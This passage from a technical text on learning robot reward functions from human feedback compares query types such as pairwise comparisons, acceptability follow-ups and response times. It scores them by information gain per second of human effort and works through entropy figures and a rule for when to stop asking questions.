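Video makes response time harder to measure, because the recorded time includes watching the clips, and a person may decide before they end. The decision boundaries, meaning how much evidence a person needs before answering, can also move. Someone in a hurry needs less evidence and answers sooner, so an algorithm that ignored this would overestimate the strength of her preferences. Response time is easy to record in any study, but an algorithm would need to estimate each person's usual speed before using response times.

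### What each question provides

The table sets the follow-up against the other questions. The entries for cost combine the user studies above with what each procedure requires.

| Question or signal | What it can reveal | Cost to the person | Is the behaviour good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability follow-up | Whether two clips are above or below the threshold | One more reply about clips she has already seen | Yes |
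| A pair that is easier to rank | Which clip is better, with fewer mistakes | None beyond the comparison | No |
| Slider | How much better one clip is | Slightly harder than a three-way choice | No |
| Which of two pairs is easier? | Which gap in return is larger | Two more clips to look at | No |
| Which features mattered? | The reasons for a choice or a conflict | A short description, or a longer session if it covers every feature | No |
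| Comparison with a stated focus | How she values a neglected feature | Less effort than without the focus, but she must ignore other features | No |
| Response time | How strong a preference is | None | No |

Only the acceptability follow-up supplies a zero point, but most of the other methods would work alongside it. For example, an algorithm could choose pairs by information gain, record response times, and present the follow-up when the person still can't decide.

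### Information per unit of effort

After an undecided answer, the program has to decide whether to ask the follow-up or move on. Besides another comparison, it could ask for a *demonstration*, where the person performs the task herself, or a *correction*, where she changes part of the robot's trajectory. It could also ask for a *binary critique*, where she approves or rejects a single trajectory. The program can compare all these questions by information gain, as long as it has a formula for how likely each reply is under each possible reward. It estimates how many bits about the reward each question should provide, divides by the effort the question takes, and picks the question with the highest result.

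Effort can mean time or reported workload, and the choice affects the ranking. Merker and colleagues compared their participants with an earlier group who had taught a robot by moving its arm. Answering comparisons was far less physically demanding (3.8 against 31.7 on a standard workload scale). Overall workload was also lower (17.4 against 24.2), but with twelve people in each group, this difference could be due to chance.

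Suppose a new comparison takes 15 seconds and provides 0.3 bits about the reward, or 0.02 bits per second. If the follow-up takes 3 seconds, because the person has already watched both clips, it needs to provide only 0.06 bits to match that rate.

The entropy of the reply limits how much it can provide. For a follow-up with two possible replies:

| Chance of the more likely reply | Entropy of the reply |
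|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 98% | 0.14 bits |
| 99.3% | 0.06 bits |

The follow-up question is least useful when the algorithm can already predict the answer. This happens early in training, when the robot breaks nearly every cup, and late in training, when nearly every delivery is fine. It also happens if a safety filter blocks bad behaviour before anyone sees it. Partly for this reason, Merker and colleagues showed people simulated trajectories. They cite work that found that reward functions trained only on acceptable behaviour score bad behaviour too highly.

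Even when every delivery is bad, the first few follow-ups can be informative, because the algorithm can't yet predict what the person will accept. If it starts by treating every acceptance rate as equally likely, it predicts a 50% chance of "both acceptable" for the first pair. After n rejections in a row, the predicted chance is 1/(n + 2), so eight rejections bring it down to 10% and the entropy down to 0.47 bits. A well-designed program would ask often at first, less as the replies become predictable, and more again when the robot's behaviour changes.

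These figures are upper bounds on what the algorithm learns about the reward, because part of the uncertainty is noise in the person's judgement. Suppose the clips are either both 0.5 points above the acceptability threshold or both 0.5 points below it, with equal probability. The algorithm can't predict the reply any better than chance, so the reply's entropy is 1 bit. But with the two-button formula and α = 1, even someone who knew the true returns could predict the reply correctly only 73% of the time, which leaves 0.84 bits of entropy. The reply provides the difference, 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 bits, about the reward. If both clips were 2 points above or both 2 points below the threshold, it would provide 0.87 bits.

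If both clips are already known to be exactly at the threshold, the reply has an entropy of 1 bit but provides no information about the reward. Choosing follow-ups only because their replies are hard to predict would therefore repeat the mistake of volume removal. In the example with 0.16 bits, the follow-up still provides about 0.05 bits per second, more than twice as much as the new comparison.

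A bit of information about the threshold isn't always as useful as a bit about the ranking, though. The algorithm should count only information that could change the robot's behaviour, and information about the threshold can do that only if the robot can stop and ask for help.

Bıyık and colleagues also use information gain to decide when to stop asking. They subtract a penalty for each question from the information they expect it to provide, and stop when the result is negative for every remaining question. They prove that this is the best time to stop, because further answers about the same reward tend to provide less and less information.

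The proof doesn't cover a follow-up that becomes available only after an undecided answer. To include it, the algorithm could value a comparison as

information − cost + P(undecided) × (follow-up information − follow-up cost)

and leave out the last part whenever the follow-up isn't worth its cost. Suppose each second costs 0.02 bits, and a 15-second comparison provides 0.25 bits. Its value alone is 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05, so the program would stop. If a third of comparisons end without a winner and a 3-second follow-up then provides 0.30 bits, it adds (0.30 − 0.06) / 3 = 0.08. The total is now +0.03, so the program should ask another question.
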